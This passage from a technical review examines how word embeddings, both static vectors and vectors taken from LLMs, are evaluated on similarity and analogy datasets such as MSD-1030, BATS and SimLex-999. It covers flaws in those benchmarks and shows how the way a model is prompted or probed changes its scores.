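Gladkova and Drozd object that leaving ambiguous words out of a test avoids the problem instead of solving it. Yen and colleagues built MSD-1030 around such words, starting with those that have more than one sense in Roget and are among the 10,000 most frequent in English. For each word they picked a sense at random, then a degree of relation to that sense, from synonym to completely unrelated, and then a second word related to that degree. They chose pairs this way partly because the older datasets are unbalanced. In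 WordSim-353, 67% of pairs have ratings in the upper half of the scale, and in SCWS 69% are in the lower half.

Eleven crowd workers rated each pair. Yen and colleagues told them to judge the two meanings that were most similar, as MaxSim does. The workers saw definitions of both words and had to spend at least 30 seconds on them before answering. Yen and colleagues removed unreliable workers by comparing their answers with one another and with three supervisors' ratings of 50 pairs. They then dropped pairs with fewer than seven remaining ratings, and removed the highest or lowest ratings from pairs with more than seven until seven were left. The final scores correlated with the supervisors' at 0.81 on the 50 pairs.

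On MSD-1030, using only the first sense lowered the scores, from 57.4 to 56.6 for GenSense and from 51.4 to 48.4 for SenseRetro. Separating the senses more sharply helped on this dataset. The dataset also exposes failures on less common senses. Raters placed "distribute" and "partition" 78th in similarity among the 1,030 pairs, because both can mean "divide". GloVe placed the pair 915th and GenSense 863rd, although GenSense has separate vectors for the senses.

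This supports the claim that the extra senses earned no credit on the older datasets, though less firmly than Yen and colleagues suggest. GenSense gains only 0.8 points from its extra senses. MSD-1030 also differs from the older datasets in more than its words, because its raters followed the same rule as the scoring method. The extra senses might have helped on WordSim-353 too if its raters had been given definitions and told to choose the closest meanings. Yen and colleagues also used Roget both to choose many of the pairs and to train the two models, which may favour vectors that follow the thesaurus closely.

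MSD-1030 has other weaknesses. Its senses were drawn at random, so a rare sense was as likely to appear as a common one, which Yen and colleagues acknowledge may not match real use. The ratings correlated at only 0.31 with the degrees of relation the pairs were supposed to represent. Removing extreme ratings overstates how much the raters agreed, which weakens the comparison of agreement with other datasets. The dataset still presents words without sentences, so it can't measure use of context either.

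### Accuracy and the number of senses

If static vectors blend senses, they should do worse on words with more senses. Yang and Yin tested this on the nouns in SimLex-999 and on 3,000 pairs from SimVerb-3500, a dataset of verb pairs rated for similarity. They grouped pairs by the number of senses that both words have in WordNet and calculated a correlation for each group. For comparison, they also measured similarity without vectors, by counting the links on the shortest WordNet path between the closest senses of the two words.

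| Senses per word | Pairs | word2vec | GloVe | WordNet path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, up to 2 | 91 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Nouns, 2 to 4 | 152 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Nouns, more than 4 | 102 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Verbs, up to 3 | 344 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Verbs, 3 to 8 | 480 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Verbs, more than 8 | 319 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.55 |

For verbs, the static vectors get steadily less accurate as the number of senses increases, and GloVe's ranking of the verbs with the most senses is no better than chance. The human ratings of these verbs can't be just noise, because the WordNet method still reaches 0.55 on the same pairs. Word frequency doesn't explain the decline. Verbs with many senses tend to be common, but when Yang and Yin grouped the verb pairs by frequency, GloVe did slightly better on the most common verbs (0.29) than on the rarest (0.24).

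Nouns don't follow this pattern, since the static vectors did worst on nouns with the fewest senses. But the groups are small, and with 91 pairs chance can move a correlation by about 0.2 in either direction, so the noun results don't establish a trend. The evidence that extra senses lower the scores of static vectors therefore comes mainly from verbs, but the older datasets consist largely of nouns, and RG-65 contains only nouns.

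### Analogy answers found by nearness

A program that solves analogies by vector arithmetic is not allowed to answer with any of the words in the question. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", it cannot answer "man", "king" or "woman". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, examined how much this rule contributes to scores on the Google set. When he allowed all words as answers, the closest word was the third word in the question ("woman" in this example) in 93% of cases and the second ("king") in another 5%. Linzen acknowledges that a person would also rule out the words in the question, but the method's success is supposed to show that the vectors are arranged in a particular way. If the program gets the right answer only after discarding the closest words, the arithmetic may not explain its success.

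In an example with invented vectors, "cat" is (1, 4), "cats" is (1.2, 4.4), "banana" is (5, 1) and "bananas" is (5, 1.8). Then cats − cat + banana gives (5.2, 1.4). Its cosine is 0.998 with "banana" and 0.997 with "bananas", so the closest word is "banana". The program discards it and gives the correct answer, "bananas", even though the step from "cat" to "cats" differs from the step from "banana" to "bananas". "Bananas" was already the closest word to "banana" before any arithmetic.

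Linzen measured how often such shortcuts succeed. Choosing the nearest neighbour of c answered 70% of the plural questions correctly. Subtracting the difference between a and b instead of adding it, which should give wrong answers, still got 45% right. The shortcuts did much worse on average across all categories. In one set of word2vec vectors, choosing the nearest neighbour of c averaged 24%, compared with 60% for the full method, so the arithmetic usually contributes something.

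The shortcuts also affect comparisons between models. Linzen trained three sets of word2vec vectors that differed only in how many neighbouring words the training used.

| Words on each side | Full method | Nearest neighbour of c | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 42 points |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 33 points |

Of the three sets of vectors, the one with the lowest accuracy provides the strongest evidence of the regular arrangement that the test is meant to detect.

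*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found the same dependence on nearness in BATS, where the accuracy of both GloVe and word2vec fell as the distance between c and the correct answer grew. This helps explain why GloVe answered about 59% of inflection questions correctly ("follow" to "follows") but only 8% of word-formation questions ("argue" to "argument"), where the paired words occur in less similar contexts. A word takes part in many relations and can't be close to its counterpart in all of them. A high score therefore shows partly that the vectors place words close together for the relations the test's makers happened to choose.

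### Analogy questions with more than one answer

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. For example, the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the program isn't allowed to give. Rogers and colleagues found this problem in BATS categories such as colours, the languages of countries, and the young of animals.

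Other questions have too many reasonable answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?" "Den" is right if the river is the trout's home and "savanna" if it is a habitat, and one could defend "zoo". Reversing a question can create the same difficulty. Linzen found that accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when the program had to name the city rather than the state. A state has many cities, but only one of them counts as correct.

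BATS partly solves this problem by accepting several answers to some questions. Gladkova and colleagues took the additional answers from WordNet and included phrases as well as single words, but Rogers and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every acceptable answer. BATS also only partly deals with words that have several senses. The part-of-speech filter in its grammatical half doesn't remove words with several senses within the same part of speech. In the unfiltered semantic half, Gladkova and colleagues tried to leave out clearly ambiguous cases, such as the prophet Muhammad in a list of people and their occupations, since many people share the name. Ambiguity affects even the standard example of "king" and "queen". Rogers and colleagues note that the vector for "queen" also reflects text about the band Queen, so the difference between "king" and "queen" can't exactly match the one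 between "man" and "woman".

Multiple-choice questions don't need a complete answer key. Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, converted the Google set and BATS into questions with four word pairs, one of them correct. For Paris and France, the wrong options might be Rome and Oslo, Germany and Canada, or Argentina and peso. They avoided taking wrong options from relations so similar to the tested one that those options might also be correct. The new format is fairer but tests something different, because a model only has to recognise the best of four pairs. Guessing also gets a quarter of the questions right, whereas guessing a word from a large vocabulary almost never succeeds.

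A low score on the original format doesn't show that the vectors lack the information. Rogers and colleagues tested GloVe on the counterpart of "marry", using ten different example pairs of verbs with and without the prefix "re-". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed", and "adjust" and "readjust" to "marrying". They also tried LRCos, a method that learns from many example pairs instead of one. For the king question, it learns what female terms have in common from words such as "sister" and "wife", then finds the word closest to "king" that fits with them. It was much more accurate than vector arithmetic on the same vectors. The Association for Computational Linguistics accordingly recommends, on its wiki page *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, using analogy tests to describe vectors, not to evaluate them. LRCos still does best when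 the answer is close to c, and it can't handle relations such as synonymy, where the answers have nothing in common.

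## Comparing vectors from old and new models on the same datasets

The simplest way to compare a static embedding with an LLM is to take one vector per word from each and test both on the same dataset. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) did this with 13 models in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, extending a comparison of six by Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024) in *Word Embeddings Revisited*. The LLMs did worse on average than the smaller models, partly because of how researchers derive one vector per word from a model that doesn't have one.

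### Thirteen models on one analogy set

Mahajan and colleagues call a model an LLM if it has more than a billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Five of their seven LLMs (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM) are general text predictors. The other two, OpenAI's ADA-002 and Google's PaLM2 model Gecko, are products that turn text into vectors. Of the six smaller models, which they call classical, word2vec and GloVe are static, but SBERT, SimCSE, USE and LASER are neural networks that compute vectors for whole sentences. So the study doesn't simply compare static embeddings with contextual ones.

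They fed each word into the model by itself and used the final hidden state, the vector in the last layer, as the word's vector. If the model split the word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They then ran BATS, the analogy set with 40 relations, and tried several ways of finding the answer.

One of these is the vector arithmetic described earlier, which researchers call 3CosAdd. The name comes from an equivalent formula. If all the word vectors have length 1, the program picks the word d with the highest value of

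cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

This gives the same answer as finding the word closest to f(b) − f(a) + f(c), because the length of that sum is the same for every candidate. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", a good answer is close to "king" and "woman" and far from "man".

Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, argued that this arithmetic depends too much on the peculiarities of individual words. They proposed two alternatives that use many example pairs. 3CosAvg averages the difference between b and a over all the examples. LRCos, which Rogers and colleagues also tried, trains a classifier, by logistic regression, to estimate the probability that a word belongs to the same class as the known answers, and picks the word with the highest value of

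P(d belongs to the class) × cos(d, c)

Suppose the task is to find the female counterpart of "king", and each candidate's score is its probability of being a female term multiplied by its cosine with "king". With invented numbers, "prince" has a high cosine but is unlikely to be a female term, so it scores 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. "Wife" scores 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and "queen" has the highest score, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

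The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 13 models. The last two columns average the results for the two grammatical and the two semantic categories of BATS.

| Model | LRCos | 3CosAdd | 3CosAdd, grammatical half | 3CosAdd, semantic half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 | 38% | 41% | 72% | 11% |
| PaLM2 Gecko | 53% | 40% | 68% | 12% |
| GloVe | 49% | 35% | 54% | 16% |
| word2vec | 46% | 32% | 55% | 10% |
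| SBERT | 49% | 24% | 43% | 6% |
| LLaMA2 | 13% | 14% | 25% | 4% |
| LLaMA3 | 5% | 5% | 9% | 1% |

Mahajan and colleagues say in their abstract that LLMs perform better on analogies. This was true of the six models in the 2024 comparison, where the three LLMs averaged 32% under 3CosAdd and the three smaller models averaged 21%. It is no longer true among the 13 models, where the seven LLMs average 16% and the six classical models average 22%. Only the two LLMs built to produce vectors beat GloVe.

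ADA-002's lead over GloVe comes from the grammatical half of the test, mainly from word formation ("argue" to "argument"), where it scores 68% against GloVe's 35%. LLMs process words in pieces, and related words often share a piece, which probably helps with these questions. GloVe represents "argue" and "argument" as unrelated symbols and can connect them only through the contexts they share. On the semantic half, GloVe has the highest 3CosAdd score of all 13 models. ADA-002's lead also depends on the method, since it falls from first place under 3CosAdd to sixth under LRCos.

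Mahajan and colleagues decline to call any embedding inherently "better" than another, citing published objections to analogy tests, including Linzen's, and their own reliance on cosine similarity. Freestone and Karmaker Santu made the same reservation in 2024. It is sensible, but it fits poorly with the same paper's statement that ADA-002 and PaLM "outperform" the classical models.

### Did every model choose from the same words?

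An analogy test gets harder as the number of candidate words grows. Mahajan and colleagues say they used the same list of about 80,000 WordNet words for every model, for fairness. But word2vec had vectors for only about 50,000 of them and GloVe for about 60,000, so both models had fewer wrong answers to choose from. Removing wrong candidates can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can't make a right answer wrong. If the missing words included some of the correct answers, the effect on the score depends on whether the researchers skipped those questions or marked them wrong.

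Elsewhere in the study, Mahajan and colleagues measured how closely the models agree on the similarity of word pairs, but left out word2vec and GloVe because their vocabularies differ from those of the other models. The analogy results needed the same caution. The true gap between ADA-002 and GloVe may be larger than six points, and the gap between GloVe and LLaMA3 may be smaller than thirty. However, having a quarter fewer candidates is unlikely to explain a score seven times as high, and the gap between LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 isn't affected because both were tested with the same list of candidates.

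### Why LLaMA3 scores so low

LLaMA3 is newer than LLaMA2 and better at most tasks. Mahajan and colleagues quote scores of 66.6% for LLaMA3 and 46.2% for LLaMA2 on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. On BATS, however, LLaMA3 gets about a third of LLaMA2's score. If BATS accuracy measured a model's word knowledge, LLaMA3 would have less of it than LLaMA2, and far less than a table of vectors from 2014.

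A better explanation is that the vectors taken from LLaMA3 are unsuitable for the arithmetic. Mahajan and colleagues also tried a baseline that skips the arithmetic and picks the nearest neighbour of one word in the question. Averaged over the four categories, this baseline gets 6% with LLaMA3's vectors, slightly more than the 5% from 3CosAdd, the arithmetic method. The arithmetic also lowers accuracy for Mistral, OLMo, OpenELM and SimCSE, but raises it from 16% to 35% for GloVe. When a method does worse than its own baseline, its score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

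SimCSE's results make it doubtful that size or age is the cause. SimCSE is a small model of the same kind as SBERT and scores nearly as well on a standard sentence-similarity benchmark (74.3 against 78.9), but it gets 2% on BATS, while SBERT gets 24%.

Mahajan and colleagues also measured the angle between a word's vector on its own and its vectors in sentences. For SBERT this angle averages between 45 and 56 degrees, depending on the type of sentence. For LLaMA3 it is between 63 and 79, and for LLaMA2 it reaches 88, almost a right angle. The researchers count a large angle as a success because it shows that context affects the vector. But by the same measure, LLaMA2's vector for a lone word, the only kind of vector the analogy test uses, has almost nothing in common with its vectors for that word in sentences.

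### Cosines in a crowded space

Cosine similarity works less well on the internal vectors of language models than on static embeddings. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's LLMs, and found that the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. In GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so a cosine of 0.9, which would indicate a close relationship in word2vec, might mean nothing.

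Crowding alone needn't lower a similarity score, because Spearman correlation uses only the ranking. The larger problem is what causes the crowding. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of the individual dimensions. The contribution of dimension i is

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and the contributions add up to the cosine. In BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models, between one and five of the 768 dimensions dominated the total. In two layers of a model called XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random words.

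This can change a ranking. Let "cat" be (1, 0, 10), "dog" (1, 0, 3) and "tax" (0, 1, 10), and suppose that only the first two numbers relate to meaning. By those numbers, "cat" and "dog" are identical and "tax" is unrelated to both. But the cosine over all three numbers is 0.975 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.990 for "cat" and "tax", so "cat" is ranked closer to "tax" than to "dog".

In real models too, a cosine can depend almost entirely on dimensions that barely affect the model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension from word2vec vectors, the cosines from the remaining dimensions accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the original ones. In the eleventh layer of BERT, they accounted for 4.6%. The dominant dimensions mostly reflect punctuation and the position of a word in the text, and setting them to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

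The position effect matters for tests that feed in single words, because a lone word is in first position unless the software puts a start marker before it. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two words or word pieces is above 0.99 when both are in first position, compared with 0.62 in other positions. Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test LLaMA3, so this may not be why its score is so low, but the effect is large enough to be worth checking for whenever lone-word vectors are used.

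To correct this, they standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no dimension could dominate. This brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in almost every layer of every model. Before the correction, the last layers seemed to contain much less information about word meaning than the middle ones, but afterwards the last layers did as well as the middle ones or better.

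Mahajan and colleagues applied a weaker correction, subtracting the average vector but not dividing by the standard deviation. This brought the average cosine between random words close to zero for ADA-002 and PaLM but left it well above zero for LLaMA and Mistral. They interpret the remaining similarity as an inherent property of those models. In Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, subtracting the average vector alone was not enough to correct the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

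A more ordinary reason may be that a few words with unusual vectors kept the average cosine high after the correction. Suppose that nine words have the vector (1, 0) and a tenth has (0, 1). Subtracting the average, (0.9, 0.1), leaves nine vectors of (0.1, −0.1) and one of (−0.9, 0.9). Of the 45 pairs of words, 36 now have a cosine of 1 and nine have a cosine of −1, which gives an average of 0.6. In any case, the analogy test used uncorrected vectors. The BATS scores are identical in an earlier preprint by Mahajan and colleagues, which didn't apply the correction at all.

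Uncorrected cosines are also hard to interpret by eye. Freestone and Karmaker Santu plotted the cosines of related and random word pairs and listed ADA-002 among the three models that separated the two groups best. A year later, Mahajan and colleagues looked at the same kind of plot and listed ADA-002 among the models that separated the pairs poorly.

### Does a large angle mean a different sense?

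The same study also tests words in context. Mahajan and colleagues drew 1,200 nouns, verbs and adjectives from WordNet and had an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write five sentences for each, using the word in different senses. They took the word's vector from each sentence and measured the average angle between the first vector and the other four. In their view, a large angle shows that a model captures the word's different meanings. OLMo had the largest average angle, and they call the model "adept at detecting polysemy".

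They ran the same measurement on sentences in which the word keeps its meaning. In one set the words of each sentence are shuffled, in another active sentences are made passive, and in a third the sentences are paraphrased. These sets make useful controls, although the study doesn't use them that way. The table gives the average angles in degrees.

| Model | Different senses | Shuffled words | Active and passive | Paraphrase |
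|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 43.7 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA2 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 45.8 | 40.6 |
| Mistral | 58.6 | 42.7 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| OLMo | 63.6 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| SimCSE | 54.6 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 25.0 |
| SBERT | 46.3 | 17.4 | 20.2 | 26.1 |

OpenELM is missing because its published results for shuffled words match those for active and passive sentences to two decimal places on all three of the study's measures, which looks like a copying error.

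For LLaMA3, a change of sense turns a word's vector by 55.6 degrees and shuffling the words turns it by 52.9, so the two are hard to tell apart from the angle alone. Even switching from active to passive, which doesn't change the word's meaning, turns the vector by 43.7 degrees. Most of the 55.6 degrees must therefore come from something other than the change of sense.

The models rank differently when the angles for paraphrases are used as a baseline. A change of sense adds about 16 degrees for LLaMA3, 20 for OLMo and 30 for SimCSE, the small model from the "classical" group, which therefore separates senses most clearly. This comparison is more informative than the raw angle, but it is rough, because the paraphrases may differ from one another less than the sentences with different senses do, and an extra degree needn't mean the same thing in every model.

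Ethayarajh's results also support this. Words like "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most variable vectors in all three models he tested, although they are not normally considered ambiguous. He concluded that the variation in a word's vectors comes from the variety of its contexts rather than the number of its senses.

The generated sentences also have problems. In the published example, for the word "address", a CEO delivers an address to employees in the first sentence and a speaker begins her address by thanking the audience in the fourth, so one of the four comparisons involves no change of sense. The fifth sentence begins "Please address the envelope". LLaMA3 and the other text predictors can use only "Please" as context for "address", because "the envelope" comes after it. Mahajan and colleagues had asked for sentences with the word in the middle or near the end to avoid this.

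### Averaging a word over many sentences

If a word on its own is unnatural input for an LLM, researchers can take its vector from real sentences instead. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, collected sentences containing a word, computed its vector in each and averaged the results:

E(w) = (1/N) × [v(w, s₁) + v(w, s₂) + … + v(w, s_N)]

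Here v(w, sᵢ) is the vector of word w in sentence sᵢ, and N is the number of sentences. They applied the method to five models and found that averaging over many contexts significantly improved results on similarity tests. Timkey and van Schijndel used the same method, with 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences per word, for their comparison with human ratings.

The choice of layer also affects scores. Ethayarajh used a method similar to averaging, representing each word by the direction that best fits all its vectors (their first principal component). On SimLex-999, vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.32 and those from its last scored 0.23, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. GPT-2's first and last layers scored 0.17 and 0.14. These figures could support a claim that contextual models beat GloVe or that they lose to it, depending on the model and the layer. The figures are also hard to compare with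 those of other studies. GloVe scored 19% on the Google analogy set in his study but 80% in Gladkova and colleagues' test, so the setups must differ considerably.

*Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) averages each word's vectors over 100 sentences, then corrects for dominant dimensions by discarding the few directions in which the vectors vary most, about one for every hundred dimensions. Averaging is slow because the model has to process many sentences for every word. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) gets better vectors by adding a short prompt to the word instead.

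An averaged vector is still a static embedding, so it merges a word's senses, as in the earlier "bank" example. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, show how much this can lower scores, using only static vectors. They trained a separate vector for each part of speech a word can have, such as the verb "run" and the noun "run". With 300 dimensions, the separate verb vectors raised the correlation on the verb dataset SimVerb-3500 by 0.024 to 0.029. When they averaged each word's vectors back into one, the scores fell to within 0.004 of those of ordinary embeddings. They report no significance tests, but the separate vectors helped at every size they tried. Averaging an LLM's vectors also merges a word's verb and noun uses, along with all its other senses.

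### A second comparison, in Hungarian

Gedeon (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian*, limited all models to the 256,808 words they had in common to avoid the problem of unequal vocabularies. He compared static embeddings with vectors obtained in three ways from huBERT, a Hungarian version of BERT, and XLM-R, a multilingual model. The first method gave the model each word on its own, and the second averaged a word's vectors over sentences. The third, X2Static, from *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021), trains new static vectors in the style of word2vec, using a contextual model for information about the surrounding text.

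Gedeon ran a Hungarian analogy test modelled on the Google set. He also used the vectors as input to a small network that labels each word in a text with its part of speech. The tagging figures below are for the largest version of that network.

| Vectors | Source | Analogy accuracy | Tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | static embedding | 71% | 90.0% |
| huBERT | X2Static | 49% | 94.0% |
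| huBERT | averaged over sentences | 18% | 87.4% |
| huBERT | single words | 17% | 93.2% |
| XLM-R | X2Static | 37% | 93.8% |
| XLM-R | averaged over sentences | 18% | 52.6% |
| XLM-R | single words | 1% | 78.4% |

FastText, a successor of word2vec that also uses the spelling of words, easily scores highest on the analogy test. But huBERT's accuracy ranges from 17% to 49% and XLM-R's from 1% to 37%, with no change to either model. These ranges are as large as many of the differences between models in Mahajan and colleagues' table, where every LLM vector came from a single word.

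Averaging helped huBERT very little, in contrast to the results of Bommasani and colleagues. This may be because Gedeon's version averages the vectors of whole sentences instead of only the vectors of the word. X2Static trains new vectors on new text, so its improved scores reflect that training as well as what huBERT had already learned.

The vectors rank quite differently in the tagging task. The single-word vectors from huBERT, which failed at analogies, do better than FastText. ELMo, which got 18% of the analogies right, scores highest at 94.6%. So the analogy scores would have been a poor guide to choosing vectors for this task.

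An overall score can also hide the mix of questions in a test. Questions about world capitals make up 45% of Gedeon's analogy set, and FastText is especially good at those. On a measure that also gives credit for near misses, FastText's lead over huBERT with X2Static is 0.19 when every question counts equally and 0.11 when every category does. Gedeon left out Hungarian GPT-type models, the ones most like current LLMs, because there is no clear method for getting static vectors from them.

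### Looking for meaning in part of the vector

An LLM's vector for a word must also represent the word's spelling, its grammar and whatever helps to predict the next word. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this other information interferes with the arithmetic, and *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* tests the idea on LLaMA2, one of the models in Mahajan and colleagues' study.

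Their method uses attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy the meaning of a previous word and others that copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues added up the weights of 80 meaning-copying heads to get a matrix L, and multiplied each word's vector by it. They then checked whether the arithmetic works on the transformed vectors, for example whether

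L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China ≈ L·Beijing

Accuracy rose from 47% with the raw vectors to 80%. The form-copying heads also improved arithmetic on spelling and grammar, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". The results held up when the transformation was reduced from 4,096 dimensions to 256, which suggests that the relevant information occupies a small part of the vector. *Functional Subspace* (2026) proposes more generally that LLMs represent concepts in particular subspaces, where simple vector arithmetic works.

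These percentages aren't comparable with the 14% that LLaMA2 gets on BATS. Feucht and colleagues used other analogies, picked the best layer for each relation, and let the program choose only among the words in that relation's own list. For currencies, that list covers 30 countries and so has at most 60 words, instead of 80,000. But they didn't exclude the words in the question, which makes their test stricter in that respect. The useful comparison is between 47% and 80%, because the model, the questions and the candidates are the same.

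Feucht and colleagues also put a short phrase in front of each word, such as "You will have to pay in" for currencies. Without the phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower. They suggest this is because of words like "real", Brazil's currency, which a model is unlikely to recognise as money when the word appears alone.

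## Changing how the model is asked on the same dataset

Feucht and colleagues got much better vector arithmetic on currencies from LLaMA2 by putting "You will have to pay in" before each word. This prefix changes the elicitation, which is how a researcher gets a vector or an answer out of a model. Elicitation includes the wording of the input, the layer that supplies the vector and the form of the answer. If the score changes while the model and the dataset stay the same, the difference can't come from what the model has learned.

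### A few words in front of the word

In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) tested seven text embedding models, which turn text into a single vector and are used mainly for document search. Each model received the words of SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN in eight forms, four that differ only in the spaces around the word and four that put a short prompt before it. The table shows Spearman correlations on SimLex-999 for five of the models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, Voyage AI's voyage-3, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the small open model all-mpnet-base-v2.

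| Input for "dog" | OpenAI | Cohere | Voyage AI | Qwen3 | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word alone | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| space before | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| space after | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| space before and after | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| "the word dog" | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| "word: dog" | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
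| "meaning: dog" | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| "Represent the semantic concept: dog" | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

For comparison, Ranjan lists GloVe at 0.37, fastText at 0.42, word2vec at 0.44 (the abstract has 0.40) and LexVec, the best purely static method, at 0.48. Qwen3 scores lower than all four when given the word alone and higher than all four with the longest prompt. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that static embeddings are better or worse than Qwen3, depending on which test they ran.

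The prompt also changes how the newer models rank against each other. With "the word" in front, mpnet scores 0.53 and OpenAI's model scores 0.49, but with the longest prompt mpnet scores 0.51 and OpenAI's model scores 0.65. Larger models do not always score higher. On words alone, mpnet, with 110 million parameters, scores nearly twice as high as Qwen3, which has 8 billion.

The prompt is the same for every word, so it can't give the model any hint about which words are similar. The information behind the higher scores must already have been in the model, but testing the words alone didn't reveal it.

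For Qwen3, a single space before the word produces about three quarters of the total gain. Ranjan suggests that this comes from how models split text into pieces. Some treat a space as part of the word after it, so "dog" at the start of a text and "dog" in the middle of a sentence are different pieces. Others, such as mpnet, discard the extra spaces, so mpnet's first four scores are identical. But adding a space lowers the score of OpenAI's model on WordSim-353 from 0.72 to 0.55. Ranjan also suggests that models trained on sentences handle lone words badly, and that words like "meaning" prompt a model to represent what the word means. The experiment doesn't separate these three possible causes.

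Ranjan's headline results use the best prompt for each model, chosen on the same data used for scoring. The best of eight attempts scores well partly by luck, so this overstates the gain. The published tables allow a rough check, which is to choose each model's prompt by its score on MEN and then look up that prompt's score on SimLex-999. The average SimLex-999 score over the seven models is 0.43 for words alone, 0.63 with the best prompt and 0.61 with the prompt chosen on MEN. Choosing the prompt on the test data therefore explains little of the average gain, although Qwen3 falls from 0.57 to 0.47 when its prompt is chosen on MEN.

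### A definition in place of the word

A larger change is to give the model a definition and leave out the word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3. Their prompt listed examples, each with a definition, an arrow and the word defined. It ended with a new definition and an arrow, where the model would normally produce the missing word. They took the vector at that final arrow from the second-to-last layer.

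With 72 examples, these vectors reached a correlation of 0.78 on SimLex-999. FastText scored 0.46, and static vectors with one vector per WordNet sense scored 0.51. In Mahajan and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on the BATS analogies was only 5% with a LLaMA3 model's vectors for single words without context.

Unlike "meaning:", a definition is different for each word, so it gives the model new information. It also specifies one of the word's senses. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it removes the ambiguity of a word like "bat". But it changes what the test measures, since the model no longer needs to know that the word has another meaning.

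The definitions may also make the similarity judgements easier. Xu and colleagues took their examples from WordNet, where synonyms share one entry and one definition. If the definitions of the test words came from WordNet too, the model would receive identical text for both words in some synonym pairs. Averaging the static vectors of the words in each definition would be a useful control, showing how much of the 0.78 comes from the definitions alone.

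### Training a classifier or asking a question

A researcher can also ask the model a question in words. Early language models did badly at this, even when their vectors contained relevant information. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, compared the two approaches on BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all several years old by then. Their tests included Word-in-Context (WiC), where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and a four-choice version of BATS.

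For the direct question on WiC, they compared the probabilities the model gave to answers such as "yes" and "no". They tried several wordings and reported the best. For the other approach they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's vectors as input and learns from labelled examples. If h₁ and h₂ are the word's vectors in the two sentences, the probe's input is

[h₁, h₂, |h₁ − h₂|]

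where the last part is the size of the difference in each dimension.

| Model | WiC, question | WiC, probe | Analogies, question | Analogies, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 53% | 65% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | 49% | 58% | 33% | 41% |
| T5-large | 50% | 65% | 35% | 48% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models hold knowledge about word meaning that doesn't reach their output. However, the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the questions included none. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, not to answer questions, so it may have failed to follow the task. Results from Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions, support this explanation. That training, which included WiC itself, raised accuracy on the question from 50% to 59%, though the probe still did better, at 68%.

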